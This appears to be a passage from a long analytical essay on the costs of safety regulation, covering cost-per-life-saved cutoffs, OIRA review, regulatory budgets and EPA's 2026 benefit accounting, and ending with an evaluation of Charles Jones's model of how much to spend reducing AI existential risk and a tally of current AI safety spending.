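The formula gives very different answers depending on what goes into it. Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi (1999), in *The Cost-per-Life-Saved Cutoff for Safety-Enhancing Regulations*, added the effect of income on smoking, drinking and other risky habits. They estimated from data how these habits change with income, and including them made each lost dollar more deadly:

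| Estimate | Method | Cost that causes one death |
|---|---|---|
| Keeney, 1990 | Income and death rates by neighborhood | $7.25 million (1980 dollars) |
| Viscusi, 1994 | Formula | $30 million to $70 million |
| Lutter and colleagues, 1999 | Formula plus risky habits | $15 million (1990 dollars) |
| Broughel and Viscusi, 2017 | Formula with newer data | $75.4 million to $123.2 million (2015 dollars) |

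The 1999 estimate comes to about $25 million in 2015 dollars, roughly a quarter of the midpoint of the 2017 range. Broughel and Viscusi left out risky habits because later research had made the link between those habits and income less clear. One study found that people smoked more when a tax credit raised their incomes, and another found that hospital admissions and deaths from illegal drugs rose at the start of the month, when government benefits arrived.

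Their inputs were a VSL of $9.4 million and an estimate that people spend between 7.6 and 12.5 cents of an extra dollar on health care. They got the second figure by multiplying the share of income that goes to health care (10.9 percent in household surveys, 17.8 percent in national accounts) by 0.7, because health spending rises by about 0.7 percent when income rises by 1 percent. With the Department of Transportation's current VSL of $14.2 million and the same shares, the range would be about $114 million to $186 million. The true figure could be lower because the calculation leaves out what people spend on safety when they buy better cars and housing.

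Hahn, Lutter and Viscusi (2000) tested 24 federal rules in this way. They estimated that most of the rules increased deaths, but that the 24 together reduced them. The number of rules that fail the test depends on the cutoff, which is the cost per life saved above which a rule is expected to increase deaths. A year earlier, two of the three researchers had put the cutoff at $15 million. Fewer rules would fail at $99 million.

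For OSHA's arsenic rule, the result also depends on discounting. At Morrall's figure of $92.5 million per life saved, in 1984 dollars, the rule would cause more deaths than it prevents, even by the 2017 estimates. Without discounting, it would cost between $5.3 million and $13.7 million per life saved, and by the same estimates it would prevent far more deaths than it causes. Poverty probably also takes years to kill people, so an analyst who discounts the cancers a rule prevents should also discount the deaths its cost causes.

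More recent rules look much better. Broughel and Viscusi examined nine EPA air pollution rules and found that all nine cost less than their cutoff, with averages between $200,000 and $24 million per life saved. They warned that the estimates were uncertain enough that each rule might save nobody, in which case its cost would only do harm. This uncertainty is a good reason to check the science behind the rules, but it isn't evidence that they kill more people than they save.

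The method can also be useful for a rule whose cost falls on a small group. Kuchler and colleagues (1999) examined a possible ban on harvesting oysters in the Gulf of Mexico. The ban would have prevented about 17 deaths a year from food poisoning. Using Keeney's later estimate, they calculated that the fishermen's lost income would cause 8 to 12 deaths a year. With Broughel and Viscusi's much higher cutoff, the lost income would cause only a few deaths a year.

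### The fight over OSHA's rules

The argument about lost income became a political issue in 1991, after a union challenged an OSHA rule meant to stop machines from starting up while workers serviced them. Judge Williams wrote the court's opinion and a separate one, in which he rejected the union's view that weaker regulation must mean less safety. Citing Keeney, he reasoned that regulation can reduce wages, raise prices and eliminate jobs, and that people with larger incomes can lead safer lives. The other judges apparently didn't want to endorse this part of his reasoning.

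In March 1992 James MacRae, the acting head of OIRA, used the same argument to suspend his office's review of an OSHA proposal to limit workers' exposure to more than 600 air contaminants. MacRae wrote that if rules drove firms out of business or overseas, workers would lose income and become less healthy. He wanted OSHA to consider this before going ahead.

Senator Edward Kennedy called this "Alice in Wonderland economics". Senator John Glenn asked GAO to investigate. GAO found that OIRA had made technical mistakes and had used the method to get around the ban on cost-benefit analysis for these rules. It also objected that a correlation between income and health doesn't prove one causes the other. OMB gave in, and OSHA continued working on the proposal.

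Broughel and Viscusi think GAO misunderstood the method. A cost-benefit analysis compares dollars with dollars, while this method compares deaths with deaths, so in their view an agency can use it even where the law forbids balancing costs against benefits. They are right about the units, but a rule passes the test only if its cost per life saved is below V/m. In practice, then, the test is a limit on cost per life, set higher than usual. Rascoff and Revesz noted that with a low enough estimate of V/m, the test becomes almost the same as a cost-benefit test.

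GAO therefore had good reason to be suspicious in 1992, when the available estimates were low and rested on correlations. The principle is harder to reject, because a law that puts workers' health first would be a poor reason to keep a rule that killed more workers than it saved. Breyer accepted similar reasoning in his separate opinion in the 2001 air-quality case.

### Does a smaller income shorten lives?

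Sick people often earn less and spend their savings on treatment, so some of the connection between income and health runs from health to income. Education may also improve both. To separate these effects, researchers have looked for people whose income changed for reasons unrelated to their health. Broughel and Viscusi review many of these studies, and the results conflict:

- One study of Swedish lottery players found that winning improved their health and reduced their chance of dying. A later one found no effect on adults' deaths or use of health care, though it did find better mental health.
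- Deaths fell by about 2 percent in American counties where Native American tribes had opened casinos four or more years earlier.
- A change in Social Security law gave larger pensions to Americans born before 1917 than to those born just after. The group with the larger pensions died at a higher rate.
- Inheritances had little effect on physical health in the short run.

Broughel and Viscusi answer that many of the studies that found no effect covered only a few years or only older adults, while money may matter most in childhood. This is plausible, and the evidence that family income affects health is stronger for children. But the formula depends on people spending less on safety when they lose income, and on that spending being effective. If people cut other spending before medical care, or if the care they give up would have helped them little, fewer people will die than the formula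 predicts.

The predicted effect is also too small for most of these studies to detect. If $100 million of lost income causes one death, someone who loses $10,000 faces an added risk of one in 10,000. A study would need a huge number of lottery winners to detect a change that small, so finding no effect doesn't refute the formula. The studies that found fewer deaths don't confirm it either, because an effect large enough to detect would usually be far larger than the formula predicts.

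*Federal Regulation and Mortality in the 50 States* (2022) tested this more directly by comparing American states between 2000 and 2014. It found that a 1 percent increase in federal regulation of a state's economy was associated with a rise of 0.53 to 1.35 percent in an index of deaths. This effect is much too large for lost income to explain. About 2.5 million Americans died each year in that period, so a rise of 0.53 percent would be about 13,000 deaths a year if the index moved in line with deaths. If every $100 million of lost income led to one death, 1 percent more regulation would have to cost $1.3 trillion a year to cause that many. The increase in deaths more likely had other causes, such as the decline of heavily regulated industries in some states.

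The number of deaths caused by a rule's cost also depends on who pays, because losing $1,000 is more dangerous for a poor family than for a rich one. Chapman and Hariharan (1996) estimated that causing one death takes about twice as much lost income among the richest fifth of Americans as among the poorest fifth. Rascoff and Revesz concluded that a government worried about these deaths could keep the rule and change who pays for it. This is a good answer when the government can compensate poor households, but much of a rule's cost reaches them through prices and wages, where it is hard to trace.

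Some of the money also becomes other people's income. Portney and Stavins (1994) pointed out that if cleaning up waste sites gives work to unemployed people, or if pollution rules raise the incomes of those who make the equipment, then by the same argument these people should live longer. This is true for someone who would otherwise have had no job, but an engineer who would have earned the same salary designing something else gains nothing from the rule, and the country loses what she would have designed. Suppose a rule costs $100 million, and $20 million of that goes to workers who would otherwise have earned nothing. The net loss of income is $80 million. If every $100 million of lost income leads to one death, the rule's cost would lead to 0.8 deaths instead of one.

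## Can central review or a cap on regulatory costs correct the problem?

OIRA had been reviewing other agencies' rules for 11 years when it held up OSHA's air contaminants proposal in 1992. Congress created the office in 1980 to control paperwork, and in 1981 President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 gave it the much larger job of reviewing regulations. President Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which still governs these reviews.

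Central review looks well suited to correcting tunnel vision, because one office reads the rules of many single-hazard agencies and reports to a president who is responsible for all of them. Breyer's proposed corps of officials would have been a stronger version of central review. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran the review office, wrote in 2002 that overcoming tunnel vision should be one of its central tasks (quoted in Morrall 2013, *Reinvigorating, Strengthening, and Extending OIRA's Powers*).

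### How a rule goes through review

Under Reagan's order, agencies sent nearly all their rules to OMB. For a major rule, usually one with effects of at least $100 million a year, the agency also had to write a regulatory impact analysis. As far as the law allowed, the agency could regulate only if the benefits to society outweighed the costs, and it had to choose the option with the largest net benefit.

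Clinton's order limited review to "significant" rules. These include rules with effects of at least $100 million a year, and smaller ones that conflict with another agency's work or raise new legal or policy questions. The process has five steps:

1. The agency gives OIRA a list of the rules it is planning, and OIRA decides which are significant.
2. The agency sends each significant draft to OIRA with an explanation of the problem and the likely costs and benefits. For the $100 million rules, it must also estimate the costs and benefits of reasonable alternatives.
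3. OIRA's staff and other agencies comment on the draft and ask for changes. Outside groups can request a meeting.
4. OIRA clears the draft or returns it, or the agency withdraws it.
5. The agency publishes the proposal, takes public comments, and sends the final version through the same review.

When OIRA returns a draft rule, it explains why in a return letter. It might object that the agency never analyzed a cheaper alternative. The agency can still revise the rule and resubmit it, or take the dispute to the president.

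With a prompt letter, OIRA instead suggests that an agency regulate something, though the agency is free to ignore it. John Graham introduced these letters when he took over OIRA in 2001. In one of the first, OIRA urged the FDA to finish a rule requiring food labels to list trans fats, which contribute to heart disease, and the FDA did so in 2003. The FDA had already proposed the rule in 1999, so the letter may have sped it up but didn't originate it.

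Comparing alternatives is the part of the process that could catch residual-risk chasing. In the earlier example of three filters, the whole programme would pass a simple cost-benefit test. Unless the agency had listed the first filter as a separate alternative, a reviewer couldn't see that it does better by itself. Where a statute forbids the agency to balance costs against benefits, as with OSHA's limits on toxic substances, OIRA can point out the problem but can't make the agency stop at the first filter.

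Few rules get this much attention. From 1981 to 2008, when Morrall worked at OIRA, federal agencies published 129,481 final rules. OIRA reviewed 21,741 of them, or 17 percent. Only about 300 were major rules, though agencies estimated that those cost about $195 billion a year in total.

### Did review improve the rules?

In Morrall's 1986 table, rules issued after Reagan's order had a lower mean cost per life saved than earlier ones, but a higher median. One would expect this if OIRA had stopped the worst rules and left the ordinary ones alone. But the earlier group had only 11 rules, and one was the very expensive ban on DES. Without it, the earlier mean would drop from $30.4 million to about $20 million, not far above the later mean of $17 million. The median may have risen because agencies had already issued some of their cheapest rules, such as the car-design standards of the late 1960s.

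In a later study of 109 major rules issued over ten years, Morrall and Stuart Shapiro, another former OIRA economist, found no relationship between the amount of information in a rule's analysis and the size of its net benefits. Politics seemed to matter more. Rules that attracted fewer public comments, and rules issued before an administration's last six months, had higher net benefits.

Another study he worked on found that OIRA was easier on some agencies than on others. It let through weaker analyses from the Labor Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) under President Obama, and from the Defense and Homeland Security departments under President George W. Bush. Reviewers are apparently less strict with the agencies whose work the president most wants done. This seriously weakens central review as a remedy for tunnel vision, since those agencies may be the ones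 that most need checking.

None of these studies can measure what agencies would have done without review. An agency that expects objections may drop its worst ideas before it sends OIRA a draft, and those ideas leave no record. OIRA's staff used to say that they made it harder for agencies to make bad policy decisions but didn't make the decisions themselves. They may well have been right, but their claim is very hard to test.

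Morrall blamed some of the weakness on timing. In meetings, he recalled, officials and their lawyers treated the analysis as a hurdle, while the agency's own economists often sat quietly. He wanted agencies to finish their analysis and send it to OIRA before choosing an option. This seems sensible, because an analysis written after the choice will mostly defend it. He also wanted more reviewers, since OIRA's economic and technical staff had fallen by half while its other duties grew.

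Critics also charge that OIRA delays rules and is biased against protection. OSHA's limit on silica dust, which causes lung disease and cancer, is a good example of delay. OSHA sent OIRA its proposal in February 2011. Clinton's order allows 90 days for a review, but the agency's head can agree to an extension, and OIRA didn't release the proposal until August 2013. OSHA later estimated that the final rule would eventually prevent more than 600 deaths a year. If the extra review delayed those benefits by two years, it will have led to over 1,200 deaths, most of them decades later. Improvements to the rule during review could offset some of those deaths, but they would have to be large.

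The charge of bias is partly about OIRA's culture. Morrall remembers that the office's softball team proudly called itself the No-Men. The design of the process is a bigger problem, because OIRA reviews only the drafts that agencies send it. It can weaken a rule that is too strict or return one that is badly argued, but hazards that no agency has tried to regulate never come up for review. Prompt letters are the only part of the process aimed at underregulation, and they are optional for both OIRA and the agencies.

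### When analysts count only the costs

In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It announced the change in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines. Nitrogen oxides help form both pollutants. EPA still put the rule's costs and savings in dollars.

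EPA cited uncertainty, arguing that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially when it multiplied tons of pollution by an average national value per ton. That method ignores differences in weather, chemistry and how many people live nearby. EPA also argued that the effects of pollution have become harder to estimate as the air has become cleaner. A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that "not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering". EPA plans to keep counting tons of emissions, and to restore the dollar values once it trusts the models.

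Economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, answered EPA point by point in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. They noted that EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that panels of outside scientists had repeatedly approved its methods. Cost estimates are uncertain too, yet the turbine analysis covers that uncertainty in only a few lines and still gives the costs in dollars.

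EPA and the Resources for the Future economists disagree most sharply about air that already meets the national standard. EPA suggested that the benefits of reducing pollution below the standard may need separate treatment, because people widely understand the standard as the line between clean and unacceptable air. If the harm stopped there, spending to clean the air further would be a clear case of residual-risk chasing. But the economists pointed out that in 2024 EPA itself cited evidence of a straight-line relationship between fine particles and deaths, with no safe threshold. On that evidence, the same reduction in pollution prevents about as many deaths below the standard as above it.

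EPA is right that a single figure can mislead people, but giving a range solves that problem much better than leaving the figure blank. Officials comparing dollar amounts can easily treat a blank as zero, which is also a very precise estimate. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, told NPR in a report carried by GBH that no law requires EPA to weigh costs and benefits in a particular way. He added that a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis has to try to put both in dollars.

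The turbine rule shows how much can depend on the missing number. It loosens the limit for a group of large, efficient turbines that burn less fuel but emit more nitrogen oxides. EPA assumed companies would build two to four of them every five years, and estimated net savings of $53.2 million to $106.4 million from those built by 2032, at a 3 percent discount rate. The savings include 30 years of fuel for each turbine, but EPA's emissions table stops in 2032. If the extra emissions also continue for 30 years and are discounted at the same rate, the looser limit does more harm than good once a ton of nitrogen oxides causes more than about $11,000 in damage, and EPA's analysis does not show whether it does.

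Resources for the Future's *Pending Deregulation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Could Create Significant Negative Health Effects* reports that EPA went on to leave such estimates out of three more rules, on vehicles, power plants and waste incinerators. Two sets of power plant standards that EPA repealed in 2026 show what this does to a review. These are EPA's own estimates from 2024, when it issued the standards:

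| Standards repealed in 2026 | Cost | Benefits valued in dollars | Net result, counting both | Net result, counting costs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants | $860 million over ten years | $430 million over ten years | $430 million loss | $860 million loss |
| Limits on carbon dioxide | $0.98 billion a year | $6.3 billion a year (health only) | $5.3 billion gain a year | $0.98 billion loss a year |

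The mercury figures come from Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*, and the carbon figures from Great Lakes Now. Repealing the mercury limits passes a cost-benefit test unless the benefits that EPA couldn't value were worth more than $430 million. Repealing the carbon limits fails the test by a wide margin, since the limits were expected to prevent about 1,200 early deaths a year. Counting only costs makes both repeals look like savings, but it would do the same for the repeal of any costly rule, including one requiring the first and cheapest filter in the earlier example.

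The estimates for the carbon limits have since changed a great deal. When EPA proposed the repeal in 2025, it expected savings of $9.6 billion, according to a tally by the think tank American Action Forum. By September 2026, EPA (2026) claimed more than $300 billion. Forecasts of electricity demand have risen sharply since 2024, which may explain part of the increase. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the lost health benefits alone at more than twice EPA's claimed savings. Both figures depend on modeling the power system decades ahead. But even if the health benefits were half as large as estimated, the repeal would still lose at least as much as it saved.

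### Giving an agency a budget for other people's money

In a 1980 article, DeMuth offered a different remedy, the regulatory budget. The government would cap the compliance costs each agency could impose in a year, much as Congress limits the agency's own spending. An agency that had reached its cap would have to reduce the costs of its other rules before adding a new one.

This idea is attractive because an agency's enthusiasm for its mission would encourage it to economize. An official who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed sum has good reason to drop a measure that costs $500 million per life saved and adopt one that costs $5 million. The marginal cost of saving a life would tend to become equal within each agency, but it would still differ between agencies unless whoever set the ceilings moved money to the agencies that could save more lives with it. The ceilings would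 also be hard to enforce because firms pay compliance costs themselves and don't bill the government for them.

In 2011, Britain tried a simpler version that limited the growth of costs rather than their total. For every pound of new cost to business, a department had to remove a pound of existing cost. The government raised this to two pounds in 2013 and three in 2016. An independent body, the Regulatory Policy Committee, checked the figures. Renda (2022) reports in *Regulatory Budgeting* that in the first two years, departments removed about £963 million more in costs than they added.

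Later checks found that the government had overstated its savings. Renda cites a 2016 review by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending. It found that the government had claimed savings of £0.9 billion using a measure that left out more than £8 billion of costs to business. A parliamentary committee found that the government had counted a compulsory 5 pence charge for plastic bags as a saving because it brought shops extra revenue. If the charge had been left out, the account would have shown a net cost.

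By then a law also required the government to set a target for its total effect on business costs. The target for the Parliament of 2017 to 2019 was a cut of £9 billion, but costs rose by £7.8 billion, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *One-In, Some-Out* (2021). The committee wrote that missing the target had little apparent effect on ministers' decisions. Ministers went ahead with a rule when they cared enough about it. For example, a limit on stakes at gambling machines imposed costs that outweighed all the savings from a three-year campaign against red tape.

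Canada's rule, which began in 2012 and became law in 2015, is narrower. A department that adds paperwork for businesses must remove an equal amount within 24 months. The cost of equipment doesn't count. If a new regulation requires a $45 million filter and $1 million in paperwork, the department has to offset only the $1 million. The rule could reduce needless paperwork, but it doesn't limit the cost of removing the last part of a risk. Renda described its impact as relatively small.

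Renda is more positive about such rules in general. He found that at least 20 countries had adopted one, and that governments often reported that their officials had become more aware of costs. He also found some broad exemptions. In Mexico, only 13.7 percent of proposed federal rules were subject to the requirement, and a single change to banking rules produced more than 80 percent of the savings.

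The British reviews could establish what departments had counted and left out, but not whether the country was better off, because the scheme measured costs to business and departments had done little to evaluate the wider effects of their decisions. Nobody could say whether the rules departments removed had cost more or less per life saved than the rules they kept.

### The American accounts for 2025

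President Trump introduced an American version in 2017. Executive Order 13771 required agencies to identify two rules to repeal for each new one, and to offset the new costs. President Biden revoked it in 2021. Trump's second version, Executive Order 14192 (Federal Register, 2025), raised the number of repeals to ten and required the total cost of new rules in fiscal 2025, minus savings from repeals, to be "significantly less than zero". From fiscal 2026, OMB sets a cost allowance for each agency. The order exempts rules on the military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs and immigration.

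OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* gives the official results for fiscal 2025. Agencies took 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones, a ratio of 129 to 1, and saved $211.8 billion:

| Department or agency | Deregulatory actions | Regulatory actions | Claimed savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 118 | 0 | $128.6 billion |
| Homeland Security | 32 | 0 | $47.7 billion |
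| HHS, including the FDA | 40 | 2 | $19.3 billion |
| NRC | 12 | 1 | $0.49 billion |
| EPA | 18 | 1 | $0.49 billion |
| Transportation | 78 | 0 | $0.02 billion |
| Labor, including OSHA | 26 | 0 | None |
| All others | 322 | 1 | $15.2 billion |

The ratio uses a looser test for deregulatory actions than for regulatory ones. OIRA counts any final action that lowers costs as deregulatory, however small, but it counts an action as regulatory only if it is significant, raises costs and is not exempt. OIRA argues that counting small cuts encourages agencies to make them. That is a reasonable incentive, but it makes the ratio useless for comparing how much agencies removed with how much they added. Fourteen agencies together took 108 of the deregulatory actions without recording savings of even $1 million.

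The $211.8 billion is also a present value, not an annual figure. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* explains that agencies normally treat each change as permanent and discount its future effects at 7 percent a year. Multiplying the total by 0.07 gives about $14.8 billion a year.

*Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026), an analysis from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, doubted that much of the savings was real. It found that 61 percent came from the Treasury, and that none of the department's 118 actions were rulemakings. Most were tax notices and declarations that old guidance was obsolete. Some of that guidance explained tax provisions that Congress had repealed more than a decade earlier, so it is hard to see who was still spending money to follow it. Homeland Security took credit for rescinding chemical security standards whose legal authority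 had lapsed in July 2023. Across the government, 428 of the 646 actions changed guidance, policy letters or internal documents rather than the Code of Federal Regulations.

The 2025 accounts seem to repeat the error that Heinzerling found in the Harvard data, this time with rules that had already expired.

But the Treasury figure may be more reliable than the GW analysis suggests. American Action Forum's *2025* (2026) lists $84 billion in savings from a 2025 Treasury rule that cut back the requirement for companies to report who owns them. If the Treasury's $128.6 billion includes that rule, most of the savings came from a requirement that was still in effect, and the claim that no rulemakings were involved is wrong. OIRA hasn't published the cost worksheets that would show whether the rule was included.

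In its own count, American Action Forum put the net savings from final rules in calendar 2025 at $129.7 billion. Without the ownership rule and the repeal of minimum staffing standards for nursing homes, which alone accounted for $55.1 billion in savings, the year's rules would have had a net cost of $9.4 billion.

The savings counted for the staffing repeal also leave out any benefits of the standards, which were meant to protect residents, and the regulatory budget gives an agency no reason to estimate those benefits. At the Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million, the $55.1 billion saved is worth about 3,900 lives. If the standards would have saved more residents than that over the period the savings estimate covers, the repeal was a mistake, even before counting injuries and illness.

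The slowdown in new rules is easier to confirm. The GW analysis found that economically significant final rules fell from 129 in 2024 to 43 in 2025. Agencies usually rush to issue rules in a president's last year, so some drop was to be expected, but the Federal Register also had fewer pages in 2025 than in the first year of either of the two previous administrations. Whether the slowdown is an improvement depends on which rules agencies didn't write.

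By mid-2026 the ratio of deregulatory to regulatory rules was only about two to one among significant rules. *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors deregulation, counted 59 significant deregulatory rules and 28 significant regulatory ones in the first half of the year. Among completed rules with effects of at least $100 million a year, the count was 25 to 12. Agencies could still reach ten to one by including smaller actions and withdrawn guidance, but the institute found that the administration had not yet shown that they had.

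Even if all the savings claimed for 2025 are real, they have little to do with Breyer's complaint. The agencies that he and Morrall mainly criticized (EPA, the NRC and the Transportation and Labor departments) together claimed about $1 billion, or 0.5 percent of the total.

### Lower total cost or lower cost per life?

Suppose an agency has two rules in force, and each costs $45 million a year. One prevents nine deaths a year. The other requires the third filter from the earlier example and prevents 0.09. The agency would like to add a new rule that costs $45 million and prevents four deaths:

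| Choice | Change in annual cost | Change in deaths prevented a year |
|---|---|---|
| Add the new rule and repeal the filter rule | None | 3.91 more |
| Add the new rule and repeal the better old rule | None | 5 fewer |
| Repeal both old rules and add nothing | $90 million less | 9.09 fewer |

Under a one-for-one cap on costs, the first two choices rank equally and the third ranks best. A reviewer who values each life at $14.2 million would prefer the first. The new rule's benefits are worth $57 million a year, while the filter's are worth only $1.3 million.

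An agency devoted to its mission would also make the first choice, as DeMuth's idea requires. But if firms have already bought the filters, repealing that rule saves only the cost of running them, and those firms may want new competitors to have to buy them too. An administration that wants large savings will be drawn to the third choice. The easiest choice is to repeal a rule that nobody follows any more, which changes neither the costs nor the deaths.

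A cap can therefore lower the total cost of regulation without lowering the marginal cost of saving a life, and it can raise the marginal cost if agencies give up their cheapest protections. Central review is the better remedy for tunnel vision because it can examine the last step separately. This works only if the agency analyzes that step separately, shows the benefits next to the costs, and is legally allowed to act on the result. There is little evidence that review has often achieved this, and EPA's decision on air pollution removes one of these conditions for a large group of rules.

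Agencies could make a cap more useful by reporting how many deaths each repealed rule had been preventing. Officials could then check that the old rule cost more per life saved than the new one. This check would matter more over time, because cutting rules, like cutting risks, has rising marginal costs. Renda found that countries requiring the repeal of two or three old rules for each new one grew tired of the requirement as they ran out of unnecessary costs to cut. After that, the offsets have to come from rules that still protect somebody. In 2026, NHTSA's new requirement for rear seat belt reminders counted as a regulatory action to be offset by ten repeals, regardless of how many lives the reminders might save.

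## How much should be spent on AI safety, and how much is?

An official comparing two ordinary safety rules can start from accident records, animal tests or studies of workers. Many AI researchers worry most that an advanced AI system, or people using one as a weapon, could kill everybody, and no such data exist for that danger. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of that risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how they asked. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) assessed this danger using the kind of VSL that agencies use for car safety.

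### Jones's model

Jones starts by valuing a statistical life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the payment over that time at 5 to 10 percent of income a year. That is the most they should pay to remove the whole risk, and they should pay less to remove only part of it.

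In the model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption and spending on safety, x. At the end of a period of T years, everybody dies with probability δ(x). Those who survive enjoy the rest of their lives, which are worth V. The person chooses x to maximize

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV

where u is the satisfaction that consumption gives and β discounts the future by 1 percent a year. The best x is the point where giving up one more dollar of consumption costs exactly as much as the added safety is worth. Spending lowers the risk according to

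δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. Jones sets α by assuming that a certain share of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on reducing it.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
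| Share of the risk that money could remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

With the baseline values, Jones finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best amount falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if money could remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation as large as the present population.

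Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from these ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. The zeros came mainly from cases where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. For example, the best amount in the baseline case would fall to zero if either the risk were 0.1 percent or spending were a fifth as effective.

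### Ten years of payments

The baseline result doesn't fit Jones's other figures. He values removing all the removable risk at about 60 percent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158 percent of one year's GDP, and it removes only two-thirds of that risk. Each person would pay about $134,000 to lower the chance of death by a third of a percentage point, which is about $40 million per life saved, or four times the VSL Jones uses.

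The March 2025 version of the paper seems to mix its units. It measures the value of survival in years of consumption, but it treats ten years of reduced consumption as if they cost the same as one. When all ten years are counted, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, because even the first dollars spent would save lives at a cost of about $25 million each. The best amount would also be zero in most of the simulations.

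This correction weakens Jones's claim that at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most cases, but it doesn't rule out large spending. If the other baseline values stay the same, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the lower of the two survey medians, the best amount to spend is about 8 percent of GDP a year. But the surveyed researchers weren't estimating the risk for the next ten years alone, so 5 percent may be too high here. Caring about one future generation would justify spending about 2.7 percent of GDP even if the risk is only 1 percent.

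The formula for δ(x) also makes the first billion dollars hardly more productive than the hundredth, which matters a great deal for smaller budgets. In most fields people do the cheap and useful things first, as with the first of the three filters in the earlier example. If AI safety is like that, spending $10 billion a year could be an excellent use of money even though spending 1 percent of GDP would be a waste.

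### What funders and companies spend

No public total exists for spending on AI safety, and the available figures count different things:

| Source of money or effort | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025, on track for over $1 billion in 2026 | Technical safety research, security, and building up the field |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion in the year from March 2026 | "AI resilience" and health research together |
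| Staff at four AI companies | About 373 of more than 11,000 people | Full-time work on safety, without a common definition |
| Anthropic's computing | About 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026 | Whatever the company classed as safety work |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its 2024 commitments at $168 million. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organization that will work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Smaller donors probably add several hundred million dollars a year.

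The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, has promised $25 billion for AI and curing disease. OpenAI described the promise in its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), but didn't say how much would go to each.

Government spending is harder to add up. In 2023, Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests models and researches safeguards. In the United States, the president and Congress maintained spending on asteroid defense in their 2026 budgets but cut spending on AI risk, according to *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025).

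The staff count comes from a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which compared investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the numbers for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and warns that nobody has defined what the 373 people have in common. About 200 of them work at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. When the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies for the size of their technical safety teams, only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and that team works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's restrictions.

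Computing may be a larger expense than salaries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for July 13 to 20. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Only part of that would go to research, since the company also runs its models for customers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. If Anthropic did the same in 2026, its safety work used about 3 percent of its computing, worth some $300 million a quarter or $1.2 billion a year. This figure is rough because it relies on a single week's estimate and on OpenAI's split, but it suggests that one company's computing for safety may cost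 about as much as all of Coefficient Giving's grants in this field.

World spending on AI safety in 2026 is therefore probably several billion dollars, and perhaps as much as $10 billion. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital investments in the first nine months of the year, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Big Tech Spent $557BN. It Made $543BN* (2026). Much of that went into data centers for AI. At that pace, the five companies would invest about $740 billion over the full year, so the world spends roughly one dollar or less on AI safety for every hundred they invest.

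This ratio is a poor guide to whether safety gets enough money. Data centers are expensive because they need land, chips and power stations, while useful safety research may need very little of these. An airline can be safe even though it spends far more on aircraft than on inspecting them.

Comparing spending with Jones's target is no better, because the target comes from the model with the mixed units and so can't show that spending ought to rise to meet it. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, October 2025) converted Jones's results into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States and concluded that the field was underfunded by a factor of more than a thousand. Spending has grown quickly since then. If it is now $5 billion a year, 1 percent of American GDP is about 60 times as much.

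### From dollars to lives

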